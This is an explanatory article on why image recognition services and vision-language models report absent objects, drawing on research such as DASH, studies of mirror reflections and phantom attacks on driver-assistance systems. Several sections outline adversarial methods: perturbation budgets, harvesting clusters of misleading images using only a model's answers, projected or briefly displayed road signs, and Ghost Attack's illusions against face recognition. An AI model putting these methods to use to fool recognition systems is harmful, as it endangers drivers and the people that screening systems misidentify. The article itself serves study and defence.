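# False detections in image recognition services: misleading images, deliberate attacks and defences

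## What is a false detection, and how does a service produce one?

An image recognition service takes pictures from users or cameras and returns labels, boxes around objects, or written descriptions. Online platforms use such services to screen uploads, shops use them to sort product photographs, and cars and security cameras run similar software on video. A false detection, which statisticians call a false positive, is a report that something is in an image when it is not. A reflection of a person, a repeating pattern, or a scene unlike anything in the model's training data can cause one. People also cause false detections on purpose by choosing or altering a picture to mislead the service. The opposite error is a missed detection, and the simplest way to get fewer false detections is to accept more missed ones.

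### From photograph to label

Suppose a user sends a phone photograph of some round rocks to a labelling service. The simplest model behind such a service is a classifier, which has a fixed list of labels and gives each one a number. Before the classifier runs, other software shrinks the photograph to the size the model accepts. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017), which compares two kinds of output layer, rescaled each image in its experiments to 256 × 256 pixels and kept the central 224 × 224. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 180 times as many pixels as the rescaled version, and the crop then removes 23% of the rescaled image. An object 40 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels across is less than three pixels wide after rescaling to 256, and loses most of the detail that would have identified it. Many newer models accept larger inputs, but they lose detail in the same way.

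Next, the service extracts features from the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier as two functions, one that extracts features and one that classifies them. The extractor turns the pixel values (about 150,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image) into a shorter list of numbers that depend on the edges, textures and shapes in the image. The classifying function combines those numbers into one raw score per label, called a logit.

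Bendale and Boult (2015) observed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a photograph of a shark also raises the logits for labels with similar features, such as other kinds of shark, whales and large fish, but not those for dogs or baseballs. A picture therefore only needs to share enough features with a label's training images to get a high logit for that label, and no separate step checks whether the object is there. In one of their examples, the network labelled a photograph of rocks as a baseball.

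Finally, the software converts the logits into scores, drops every label whose score is below a threshold, and returns the rest. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, Amazon's Rekognition uses a default threshold of 55%, which the customer can change. Rekognition also returns the broader categories above each label, such as "Vehicle" and "Transportation" for "car", so one mistaken detection of a car can put three false labels in the output.

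### Softmax and the fixed list

The usual function for turning logits into scores is softmax. For a list of $K$ labels with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the score of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Suppose the list contains only "baseball", "mushroom" and "tortoise", and the picture of rocks gets logits of 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and the scores are 84%, 11% and 4%. All of the probability goes to things that are not in the picture, because the formula has no term for "none of these".

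The formula also discards the overall strength of the evidence. Logits of 12, 10 and 9 give the same three scores, because the scores depend only on the differences between logits. Bendale and Boult point out that someone constructing an image can raise one label's score by lowering the activations of the others, which shrinks the denominator.

Bendale and Boult found that a threshold on softmax scores helps somewhat to reject unknown objects, but is weak. With 1,000 labels the top score could in principle be as low as 0.1%, but they found that the probability is spread thinly enough to fall below a sensible threshold for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Adding an "other" label covers the unwanted objects that the developers thought of, but nobody can collect training images of everything else in the world. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and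 Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute these high scores to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between scores. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top score was 91%.

Not every service works this way. In AWS's example, a picture gets "lighthouse" at 98.5%, "rock" at 79.2% and "sea" at 75.1%. These scores add up to 253%, so they cannot be shares of a single total. A common alternative is an independent yes-or-no score for each label, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every label can then score near zero, so the service is not forced to choose one and can return an empty list. A false label can still score high, since a logit of 2 for "baseball" gives 88%.

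### What a score of 0.8 means

A score looks like the probability that a prediction is correct, and sometimes it is close to that probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model calibrated if, of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 are correct. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was substantially higher than its accuracy.

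Guo and colleagues suggest that networks give overly high scores because of how they are trained. Training minimises a loss that keeps falling as the score of the correct label approaches 1. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the scores. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, and their networks are nine years old, so an operator has to measure how far off a current service's scores are.

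The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), classifiers are commonly overconfident, so the best value of $T$ is typically above 1, which brings the scores closer together. With $T = 2$, the rocks would score 63% for "baseball" instead of 84%, but "baseball" would still be the top answer because scaling does not change the order of the labels. Developers choose $T$ using a set of labelled images. Guo and colleagues assume that later images come from the same distribution as that set, so the correction is not guaranteed to work on other kinds of images.

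The scores in a single response may not all mean the same thing. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* lists a score between 0 and 1 for each label and each boxed object, but describes the scores of "web entities" (topics inferred from similar pictures online) as "not normalized and not comparable across different image queries". If a customer applied one threshold to both kinds of score, it would not have the same meaning for each.

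### Detectors and vision-language models

An object detector returns boxes, each with a label and a score. It also starts by extracting features, but then scores many candidate regions, often thousands, instead of the whole image. Several candidates usually cover the same object, so many detectors end with a step called non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box with the same label that overlaps it too much (overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover). It then repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.

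Detectors can normally score a region as background, so they need not report an object in every image. But they score many candidate regions per image, and each is a chance for error. If each image yields 10,000 candidates and one candidate in a million wrongly passes the threshold, up to 1% of images will contain a false box. Non-maximum suppression does not remove a lone false box, such as one around a reflection, because it removes only boxes that duplicate a higher-scoring one.

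A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a language model combines these with the question and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax runs over the model's vocabulary, so the fixed list consists of tokens, not objects. Such a model can produce the sentence "there is no baseball in this picture", which the three-label classifier cannot express. It can also fluently describe a baseball that is not there, usually with no score attached to this false detection. Token probabilities, where an operator can get them, measure how likely a token is to come next given the text so far, and that depends on the wording of the question as well as on the picture. An operator who wants a threshold has to build one, for instance by asking a yes-or-no question and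 using the probability of "yes".

### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

An image is in-distribution if the model's training data represents images of its kind, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The selfies belong to a new class, so every label the classifier can give them is wrong. An image can also differ from the training data only in appearance, like a sketch of a pizza given to a classifier trained on photographs. The sketch has a correct label, but the model might not give that label the top score.

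An adversarial input is an image that someone has chosen or altered in order to cause a wrong output. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, insist that what matters is who supplied the image and why, "not that the example itself is somehow special". Much of the research deals with a narrower case, in which the attacker starts from an ordinary picture $x$ and looks for a nearby picture $\tilde{x}$ that gets a chosen label $T$:

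$$f(\tilde{x}) = T \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\tilde{x}, x) < \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $d$ measures how different the two pictures are, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Under a typical budget, each pixel value can change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. With a small budget, the altered picture can look like an ordinary photograph.

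Attackers outside the laboratory often do something cruder. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of computing an optimal change. (They wanted a missed detection, not a false one.)

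"OOD" describes the content of an image and "adversarial" describes the intention behind it, so one image can be both. A selfie that a user uploads to the food classifier by mistake is OOD but not adversarial. If another user finds out that the classifier labels the selfie "pizza" and submits it for that reason, it is also adversarial, even though its pixels are unchanged. Some authors use the words differently. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "natural adversarial example" to the white side of a trailer that a Tesla's vision system mistook for bright sky before a fatal crash in 2016. By Gilmer and colleagues' definition it was not adversarial, because nobody had put the trailer there to deceive a camera.

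Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, measured all four combinations on classifiers with ten labels, altering images so that they would come out as "cat". The average top scores were:

| | Unaltered | Altered to get "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution image | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| OOD image | 0.53 | 1.00 |

An even spread over ten labels would give each a score of 0.10, so the unaltered OOD images already scored well above what a cautious model would return. But 0.53 is still lower than 0.99, and operators can use that gap to help spot unfamiliar images. The gap disappeared when the images were altered. These were small pictures and models from 2019, so the exact figures will differ for a modern service.

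### Thresholds and rare objects

The false-positive rate and precision measure false detections differently. The false-positive rate is the share of images without the object in which the service reports it anyway. Precision is the share of the service's reports that are correct.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images a day, 10 of which contain the object. It finds 95% of those 10, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. On average, it makes 9.5 correct reports a day and about 1,000 false ones from the other 999,990 images. Its precision is 9.5 / 1,009.5, or about 0.9%, so a person checking the reports must look at more than a hundred to find each real object. Despite this low precision, the service classifies about 99.9% of images correctly. A program that never reported anything would have an even higher accuracy, about 99.999%.

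The cause is the base rate, the share of images that contain the object at all. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of real objects that the service finds and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If 100,000 of the million images contained the object, the same service with the same threshold would have a precision of 99%. If only 10 did, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 105,000 for half of its reports to be correct. These figures are for a single label, but a service that checks 1,000 labels, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, attaches an average of about one false label to each image.

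Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also makes the service miss more real objects, typically small, dark or half-hidden ones. The first row below repeats the example above. The other two rows use invented detection rates because the actual trade-off depends on the model and the images.

| Threshold | Real objects found, of 10 | False reports a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
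| Original | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Higher | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Higher still | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Whether the last row is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does. A higher threshold removes only low-scoring false detections. Many of the noise images, whose scores averaged 91%, would still pass a threshold of 90%, and so would altered images with scores near 1.00.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amazon publicly disagreed about this setting in 2018. The ACLU had used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got 28 incorrect matches. In face matching, the score measures how similar two faces are, but the threshold works the same way. Amazon replied that the default of 80% was wrong for public safety uses, for which it recommended 99% (post excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon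 recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). GCN's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported that Amazon and an outside researcher both thought another setting would probably have produced fewer false matches, if any. They may well be right, but the ACLU had used the default, as many customers presumably do. The test also compared about 13.4 million pairs of faces, so an error rate of about one in 480,000 pairs was enough to produce the 28 incorrect matches.

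Default thresholds can mislead even when a service computes them for each customer. In customer-trained Rekognition models, each label's default threshold is the one with the best F1 score on the test images, according to AWS re:Post's *how are the assumed thresholds for amazon rekognition custom labels computed*. F1 combines precision with the share of real objects found, so it depends on how common the object is in the test set. If half of the test images contain the object, the service in the example has a precision of 99.9% on the test images but only 0.9% on the million daily images.

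## Which ordinary images make a service report absent objects?

Optics researcher Janelle Shane sent photographs of green hillsides to Microsoft Azure's image recognition service, which tagged them "sheep" although she had zoomed in and found none. Her Nautilus article *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) reports that this happened with every landscape of that type. Real animals in unusual places got the wrong labels, with sheep indoors labelled as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes.

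Shane's test was informal and is now old. She did not count her pictures, and the results may not hold for Microsoft's current service. But newer models still make the same kind of error, and researchers have since measured it on a much larger scale.

### Learned association

Shane's explanation was that many of the training photographs labelled "sheep" also showed grassy land. A label applies to the whole photograph, and nothing in it tells the network which pixels belong to the animal. If most sheep in the training set stand on grass, the features of grass raise the logit for "sheep" along with the features of wool and legs. (Reflections and pictures of objects are a different problem, because they do show the object's own features.)

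Suppose that 1,200 training images show open hillsides, and 900 of those contain sheep. The odds of sheep on a hillside are then 3 to 1. Bayes' rule combines these odds with whatever else the picture shows:

$$\text{odds}(\text{sheep} \mid \text{picture}) = \text{odds}(\text{sheep} \mid \text{hillside}) \times \frac{P(\text{other evidence} \mid \text{sheep, hillside})}{P(\text{other evidence} \mid \text{no sheep, hillside})}$$

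If fog hides everything that would distinguish a sheep from a rock, the fraction is 1, and the hillside alone produces the score of 75%. If the grass is plainly empty, the fraction should be far below 1. A fraction of 1/100 lowers the score to about 3%.

A model can give the wrong score because its customers' pictures differ from its training images. If only 2% of a customer's hillside pictures contain sheep, the right score for the foggy picture is 2%, not 75%. A model can also fail to lower the score enough when the grass is plainly empty. This probably happened with Shane's photographs, since she could inspect every part of them.

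The association between grass and sheep is often useful. A distant sheep may be only a few pixels wide after the service shrinks the photograph, and the grass around it helps the model identify it. A model that ignored the setting would report fewer sheep that aren't there, but it would also miss more real ones.

### Object hallucination

Researchers call it object hallucination when a vision-language model describes an absent object or answers "yes" when asked whether the object is there. These models can learn associations from text as well as from images. The word "chairs" is likely to follow "a kitchen with a table and", whatever the picture shows.

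*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) studied captions that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, wrote for 5,000 photographs. The model tended to mention absent objects later in the caption than real ones, and typically only once. This fits the idea that the text already written increasingly influences what comes next.

A model may still be using the picture when it reports an absent object. Attention is the weight that the model gives to each part of its input as it produces a word. Earlier researchers had linked absent objects to low attention to the image, but this attention falls as a caption gets longer, and absent objects come later. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position in the caption, the model often gave the image at least as much attention for absent objects as for real ones. An operator therefore cannot rely on average attention to find false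 detections.

*DO-Bench* (2026) separates the influence of expectation from that of poor visibility. It uses several versions of the same scene, varying how strongly the text suggests an object and how easy the visual evidence is to see. Larger models and better image encoders often improved recognition when the evidence was hard to see. But expectation could still override what the image showed, and how often this happened varied substantially between model families. A model that is better at identifying small or dim objects will therefore not necessarily report fewer absent ones.

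### Searching the web for misleading images

A test set of a few thousand photographs contains few of these errors, and its developers may not think of the objects that cause them. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, instead searched a collection of billions of web images. They looked for unaltered pictures on which a vision-language model answered "yes" to "Can a [object] be seen in the image?" while a separate object detector did not find the object. They used two methods to decide where to look:

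- **DASH-LLM** uses a language model to guess which settings could mislead. For each object, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that often accompany the object but do not contain it or any of its parts. The software then retrieved real images that matched the descriptions.
- **DASH-OPT** looks for associations that a language model would not guess. An image generator first turned each description into a picture. Over 25 steps, the software adjusted the generator's inputs to make the vision-language model more likely to answer "yes" while keeping the detector's score for the object low. The resulting picture was synthetic, so the software used it only as a query for similar real images.

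In both methods, the software then kept a retrieved image if the vision-language model answered "yes" and no box from the detector scored above 0.1 for the object. It used each of these images to search for similar ones, removed near-duplicates, and clustered the rest by similarity.

Augustin and colleagues ran the search for 380 objects on Google's small PaliGemma model and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters.

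Many of the associations are easy to understand. Images of police water cannons triggered false detections of "fireboat", and images of snowshoes triggered "dogsled". One model detected a "ptarmigan", a mountain bird, in mountain landscapes with no bird in them. Augustin and colleagues suggest that place names may be partly responsible, since Colorado, Utah and Alaska have mountains called Ptarmigan Peak. A model could learn to connect the word with the landscape from photographs with that name in their captions. Portraits of women triggered "beehive", perhaps because it is also the name of a hairstyle.

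DASH-OPT found stranger cases. Images of bath bombs triggered false detections of "bathtub", stacked oranges triggered "puck", and blue furniture triggered "bluehead", a fish. For Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, it found 40 clusters of misleading images, including 111 images with fountain pens and 66 with wooden kitchen utensils. An operator who tested only the settings that seemed likely to mislead would have missed these cases.

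The detector sometimes missed objects that were present. Augustin and colleagues checked ten random images per object for DASH-OPT on PaliGemma and found that 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the mistakes came from a few objects. For example, the detector did not count vans as cars, and it missed plush mice. If the same shares held for all 950,000 images, about 826,000 would be clear false detections. However, the search discarded every image in which the detector also reported the absent object, so it could not find errors that the two models shared.

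Augustin and colleagues grouped objects by how often they occurred in OpenImages, a large labelled collection, and their search found the most errors for the rarest group, which averaged 506 images per object. PaliGemma had been trained on a similar question about objects in that collection. A model trained on few examples of an object has less chance to learn which features belong to the object and which belong to its usual surroundings.

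### How often do these images mislead other models?

The 950,000 images cannot be used to estimate how often a service would make such an error on a typical upload, because the search kept only failures. On POPE, an older benchmark of yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs, PaliGemma answered "yes" for 137 of the 4,500 images labelled as not containing the object, or 3%. That figure overstates the error rate, because when Augustin and colleagues checked the 137 images, they found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous.

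They therefore built a harder benchmark, DASH-B. They took images that had misled one of the three original models and kept those that also misled Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision, which had made the fewest such errors among the models they tried. Two people then confirmed that the object was absent. The result is 1,341 images without the object, covering 70 objects, along with other images that do contain them. Some of the scores were:

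| Model | Correct "no" when the object is absent | Correct "yes" when it is present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 96% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 90% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 57% | 98% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 50% | 98% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 48% | 92% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 41% | 97% |

The errors carry over between models. None of the models in the table took part in the search or the selection, yet they answered "yes" to between 23% and 59% of the images without the object, depending on the model. These shares overstate how often a typical image from the search would mislead another model, because every image in DASH-B had already misled at least three. Larger models are not reliably better, as the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 did worse than the 26-billion-parameter version.

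GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy on POPE of the 18 models that Augustin and colleagues listed, at 84.2%, but the highest on DASH-B, so an operator relying on POPE would have ranked the models wrongly. The researchers conclude that POPE is saturated, meaning that good models make so few errors on it that mistakes in its labels distort the comparison.

### Newer models

All of these models are old by now, but the newest models with published DASH-B scores appear to be from 2025. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* (Wizwand, 2026), a compilation of published results, lists 68.3% for InternVL-3.5-8B and 55.8% for the larger 14B version. These accuracies combine images with and without the object, so a model that always answered "yes" would get about 50%.

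In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) had five models each describe 2,000 random everyday photographs, and measured what share of the objects the captions described as present were actually absent. The share was 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and much lower for the four newer models, from 5.7% to 8.9%. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, released in 2026, had the lowest. The true rates may be a little lower, because the photographs come from the same collection as POPE's, and that collection's labels omit some objects that are present. But these were ordinary scenes, and a model that does well on them could still fail on pictures like those in DASH-B.

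The largest commercial models also make these errors. *Fine Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) covers 29 models and reports failures by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about several images at once. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

The wording of an operator's question also affects the number of false detections. Xiao and colleagues gave InternVL-3.5-14B questions that each contained one false detail, so that the right answer was always "no". On one set of photographs, it answered about 80% correctly when the question named a single absent object, but only about 20%, well below chance, when the question was a longer description that was otherwise true. An operator who wants to know whether a picture contains a knife should therefore ask only about the knife, and not whether the picture shows a man in a red coat holding a knife beside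 a parked car.

Software that turns captions into tags can add errors. Hsu and colleagues give the example of "a bench for people to sit on", which mentions people but doesn't mean that any are present. A standard metric that matches words in captions against a list of the objects present counted about half of such mentions as hallucinations. A service that extracted tags by similar word matching would report people on an empty bench even though the caption was correct.

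### Training on hard negatives

A hard negative is a training image that lacks an object but tends to make the model report it. The DASH images are hard negatives by design, and Augustin and colleagues used them to retrain PaliGemma. For each object, the training set had 200 images without the object and 400 with it. They held back one cluster per object to test whether the training would carry over to clusters the model had not seen.

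Retraining at least partly corrected the errors. The original model answered every held-back image wrongly, because the search had selected only images it got wrong, while the retrained model got 57.6% right. Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. On the images without the object, correct answers rose from 26.4% to 45.9%, so the retrained model still reported the absent object in more than half of them.

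The gain in overall accuracy may be smaller than this, because Augustin and colleagues give two figures for how often the original PaliGemma recognised objects that were present in DASH-B, 86.4% in one table and 97.7% in another. If the higher figure is correct, the original model's overall accuracy was 62.0% and retraining raised it by 6 points. Retraining would then have made the model miss more objects that were present, since the retrained model recognised 90.0% of them. The improvement on images without the object is the same either way.

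Accuracy on other tasks fell slightly, from 57.6% to 56.5% on questions about text in images and from 83.1% to 82.4% on general questions about pictures. The captions also got slightly worse.

With an earlier version of the training set, the model answered 77.7% of the held-back images correctly, much better than 57.6%. But on Objects365, a collection in which many objects are small, the share of real objects it found fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. Augustin and colleagues think the model became worse at finding small objects because the training images that contained the object showed it prominently. When they replaced some of those images with ones from Objects365 itself, the share rose to 73.0%. An operator who adds hard negatives therefore also needs difficult pictures that do contain the object.

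The difficulty of the images also seems to matter. Xiao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 to reject questions with false details, but did not collect misleading pictures. The model improved greatly on their own benchmark, but its accuracy on DASH fell from 58.0% to 57.4%.

### Why clusters matter

A second photograph will often remove a false detection that depends on an accident of lighting or camera angle, but an error that belongs to a cluster is likely to recur whenever someone photographs the same kind of scene. A fixed camera, such as one used to check a school corridor for guns, films the same scene all day, so a single wrong association can cause many false alarms.

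Rewording the question does not reliably help. Augustin and colleagues tried ten other wordings on the images they had found. One LLaVA-NeXT model still answered "yes" to at least 74% of its DASH-LLM images with every wording. PaliGemma repeated 35% of its errors with "Is [object] in the image?", a form included in its training, but more than 65% with most of the other wordings.

Because the errors recur, people can exploit them without altering any images. Someone who notices that a photograph of bath bombs gets the label "bathtub" can find similar photographs with an image search and submit them. Each one is then an adversarial input, like the selfie submitted to get the label "pizza". The largest DASH-OPT cluster for Baumkuchen has 844 images. If someone sent them all in one day to a service that used the same model, most would probably produce false reports. The reviewers in the earlier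 example, who already had about 1,000 false reports a day, would then have nearly twice as many.

Such a person would not need access to the model's parameters, because DASH-LLM uses only the model's answers. DASH-OPT does require that access, since it adjusts its pictures using the model's gradients. An operator can run the same search first and use the clusters it finds as test images and hard negatives.

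## Why are reflections, pictures and written words taken for real objects?

A person's reflection in a mirror looks like a person because the mirror sends the camera nearly the same light as the person would, whereas nothing in Shane's photographs of empty hillsides looked like a sheep. Posters, screens and projectors can also reproduce an object's shape and colours. In all these cases, only context, such as the frame around a mirror, the flat side of a bus or a lack of depth, reveals that the object is not there. Some models also respond to an object's written name much as they respond to the object, even though the word "apple" looks nothing like an apple.

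Whether such a detection is false depends on what the service is for. A shop that sorts product photographs wants the label "shoe" for a shoe printed on a box. A system that counts people or brakes for pedestrians must detect whether someone is physically there.

Looking more closely at the object does not help much. Suppose a gym camera picks up a human shape that is either a real person or a reflection. Bayes' rule applies as it did to the foggy hillside, but a good mirror makes the fraction for the person's appearance almost exactly 1. If half of the human shapes in the camera's view are reflections, the odds that this one is a real person are still 1 to 1 after the detector has examined the face, clothes and legs. If the shape is also inside a mirror frame, and this is 50 times as common for reflections as for real people, the odds fall to 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. A detector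 that ignores the surroundings will give the reflection the same high score as the person.

### Reflections

Engineers at a surveillance company studied this problem in gyms with mirrors on the walls. In *Detecting Reflections by Combining Semantic and Instance Segmentation*, Owen and Chang (2019) note that a room with one large mirror and several people next to it can produce as many false detections as correct ones. Of their slightly more than 22,000 surveillance images, 527 contained significant reflection.

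Owen and Chang used Mask R-CNN, a detector that works in two stages. The first stage proposes many regions that might contain an object. The second takes each region separately, decides whether it contains a person, and marks the person's pixels. They expected further training on images with mirrors to teach the detector to ignore most reflections, but it still reported many of them. They traced the problem to the step between the two stages, where the detector discards what lies outside each proposed region, including the mirror's frame. The detector crops the extracted features instead of the photograph itself, so a little information about the surroundings may remain, but evidently not enough. The first stage has access to the frame, but its design requires it to propose many regions, so training cannot easily stop it from proposing some inside mirrors.

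Another type of network, for semantic segmentation, labels every pixel in one stage. Owen and Chang trained one to label pixels as "person" or "background", with reflected people counting as background. Nobody had to outline the mirrors. The network rejected almost all the reflections because its score for each pixel can depend on distant parts of the image. But it does not separate one person from another, and it is worse than Mask R-CNN at finding people.

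They therefore combined the two. For each person that Mask R-CNN reports, the software takes the set of pixels $M$ that supposedly belong to the person and averages the segmentation network's scores $p_i$ over them. It keeps the detection only if

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} p_i > c$$

Owen and Chang tried different values for $c$ and chose 0.04, so the segmentation network can overrule the detector only when it gives the region almost no chance of being a person. The more natural choice of 0.5 would have removed many real people.

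| System | False detections | Missed people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained without mirrors | 502 | 192 | 71% |
| The same, combined with segmentation | 251 | 202 | 83% |
| Detector also trained on mirrors | 300 | 188 | 80% |
| The same, combined with segmentation | 227 | 196 | 84% |

The combination halved the false detections in the first comparison but missed ten more people out of about 1,400. This comparison favours the combined system, because the segmentation network had trained on images with mirrors and the detector had not. When both had trained on them, the combination removed 73 of 300 false detections, or 24%. Training the detector on mirrors had already removed 202 of the original 502, so it was more useful than Owen and Chang's description of it as "largely ineffective" suggests.

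They also tested which clue the segmentation network was using. In an edited photograph, they pasted copies of one person in several places and changed one property at a time. The network still detected the person when they gave a copy the colours of a reflection or shrank it to the size of one. It rejected the shrunken copy inside the mirror, but detected it again when they erased the mirror's frame. Covering parts of the frame with a grey patch also raised the score of the reflected person. This was a single constructed image, but the network's remaining errors were also generally in places where something blocked the view of the frame. A mirror that covers a whole wall, with its edges outside the picture, would presumably cause the same problem. A network that relies on frames may also reject a real person standing in a doorway.

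The detectors in this experiment are seven years old. Many newer ones do not crop regions and can use the whole image when they score a box, which removes the obstacle that Owen and Chang found. But they still need training images with mirrors, labelled so that reflected people do not count as people.

### Measuring depth

With a fixed camera, the usual solution is to draw a region around the mirror by hand and set the software to ignore it. This takes work for every camera and fails if the camera or the mirror moves. It can also make the software miss a real person standing in front of the mirror.

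A second camera can provide better evidence. If two cameras are a distance $T$ apart and point in the same direction, an object at distance $Z$ appears at slightly different positions in their two images. The shift in pixels is

$$\Delta = \frac{fT}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 1,000, the cameras are 10 centimetres apart, and a wall is 5 metres away. The wall shifts by 20 pixels. A person standing a metre in front of it shifts by 25 pixels, and a poster on the wall shifts by 20, like the wall itself. The reflection of someone 3 metres in front of a mirror on that wall appears to be 3 metres behind it, or 8 metres from the cameras, and shifts by 12.5 pixels.

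A poster is easy to recognise because it is flat, but a reflection has a normal three-dimensional shape. The software can reject a reflection only if it also has the position of the wall and can calculate that the person would have to be standing behind it. Watching for longer does not help, because the reflection stays as long as the person does and moves just as naturally.

People can also use reflected light on purpose. In Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion, an angled sheet of glass reflected a hidden actor so that the audience saw a figure on the stage. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses illusions of that period to attack face recognition. Earlier researchers projected light onto a person's face, which required access to that person and to the model, and a separate computation for each attack. The new method creates its image in free space and needs none of these. The paper attributes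 the weakness to cameras reducing a three-dimensional scene to a flat image, and compares it to driver-assistance systems mistaking projected pedestrians for real ones.

### The face on the bus

In November 2018, a camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo reported Dong Mingzhu, chair of the large appliance maker Gree Electric, for jaywalking. The camera had picked up her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus, according to Tang's *AI mistakes bus side ad for famous CEO, charges her with jaywalking* (2018). The system publicly displayed her name and government ID, as it did with other supposed offenders, but got her surname wrong, according to Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018).

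The system matched the face correctly, since the face on the bus was Dong's, but it mistakenly treated a picture of a face as a person at the crossing. Amazon's advice to the ACLU, to raise the threshold for matches, would not have prevented this error, because a clear photograph of the right person should pass any reasonable threshold. Buses normally drive through a crossing while pedestrians have a red light, so a face on the side of a bus tends to appear when and where a jaywalker would.

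The police deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system to reduce false recognitions. Engadget noted that it was unclear what they could have changed. Face recognition on phones often includes a liveness check, which looks for signs of a living person, for example by measuring depth or asking the user to move. In *Chinese Facial Recognition System Confuses Bus Ad For Jaywalker* (Miller, 2018), a discussion on a surveillance trade site, John Honovich replied that such checks are hard to do when cameras capture faces over a large area.

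Simpler checks might have been enough. An object detector would probably have put a box labelled "bus" around the whole area, and a face inside such a box is either a passenger or a picture. Over several frames, the face would have moved at the same speed as the bus and kept the same expression. Neither check requires new equipment. A person who looked at the photograph before the system displayed it would also have noticed the bus immediately.

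### Projected and briefly displayed objects

The Ningbo advertisement misled a camera by accident. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) deliberately caused similar errors in advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They define a phantom as an image without depth that such a system treats as a real object. They tested two hardware versions of the Tesla Model X, which can brake and steer automatically, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver.

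In one experiment, the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla towards it at 18 miles per hour. The car braked to 14 miles per hour. In another, they used a television in place of a digital billboard and played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications in response to projected and displayed road signs.

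To find out how long a sign has to appear, the researchers projected a stop sign onto a white screen two metres in front of a Tesla for between one and 24 frames of a 24-frames-per-second video. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) was enough for the Mobileye device. According to Nassi and colleagues' own summary, a stop sign shown for the same time made the Tesla stop. Both Tesla figures can be right, because a shorter image may work on some attempts without working every time. A driver could easily miss a sign that appears so briefly in the corner of an advertisement.

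A system that ignored every object until it had been visible for a second would ignore these signs. But a car travels about 14 metres in a second at 50 kilometres per hour and 28 metres at 100, and a real pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van with less than a second's warning. The delay is easier to accept for road signs, which are normally visible for several seconds as a car approaches.

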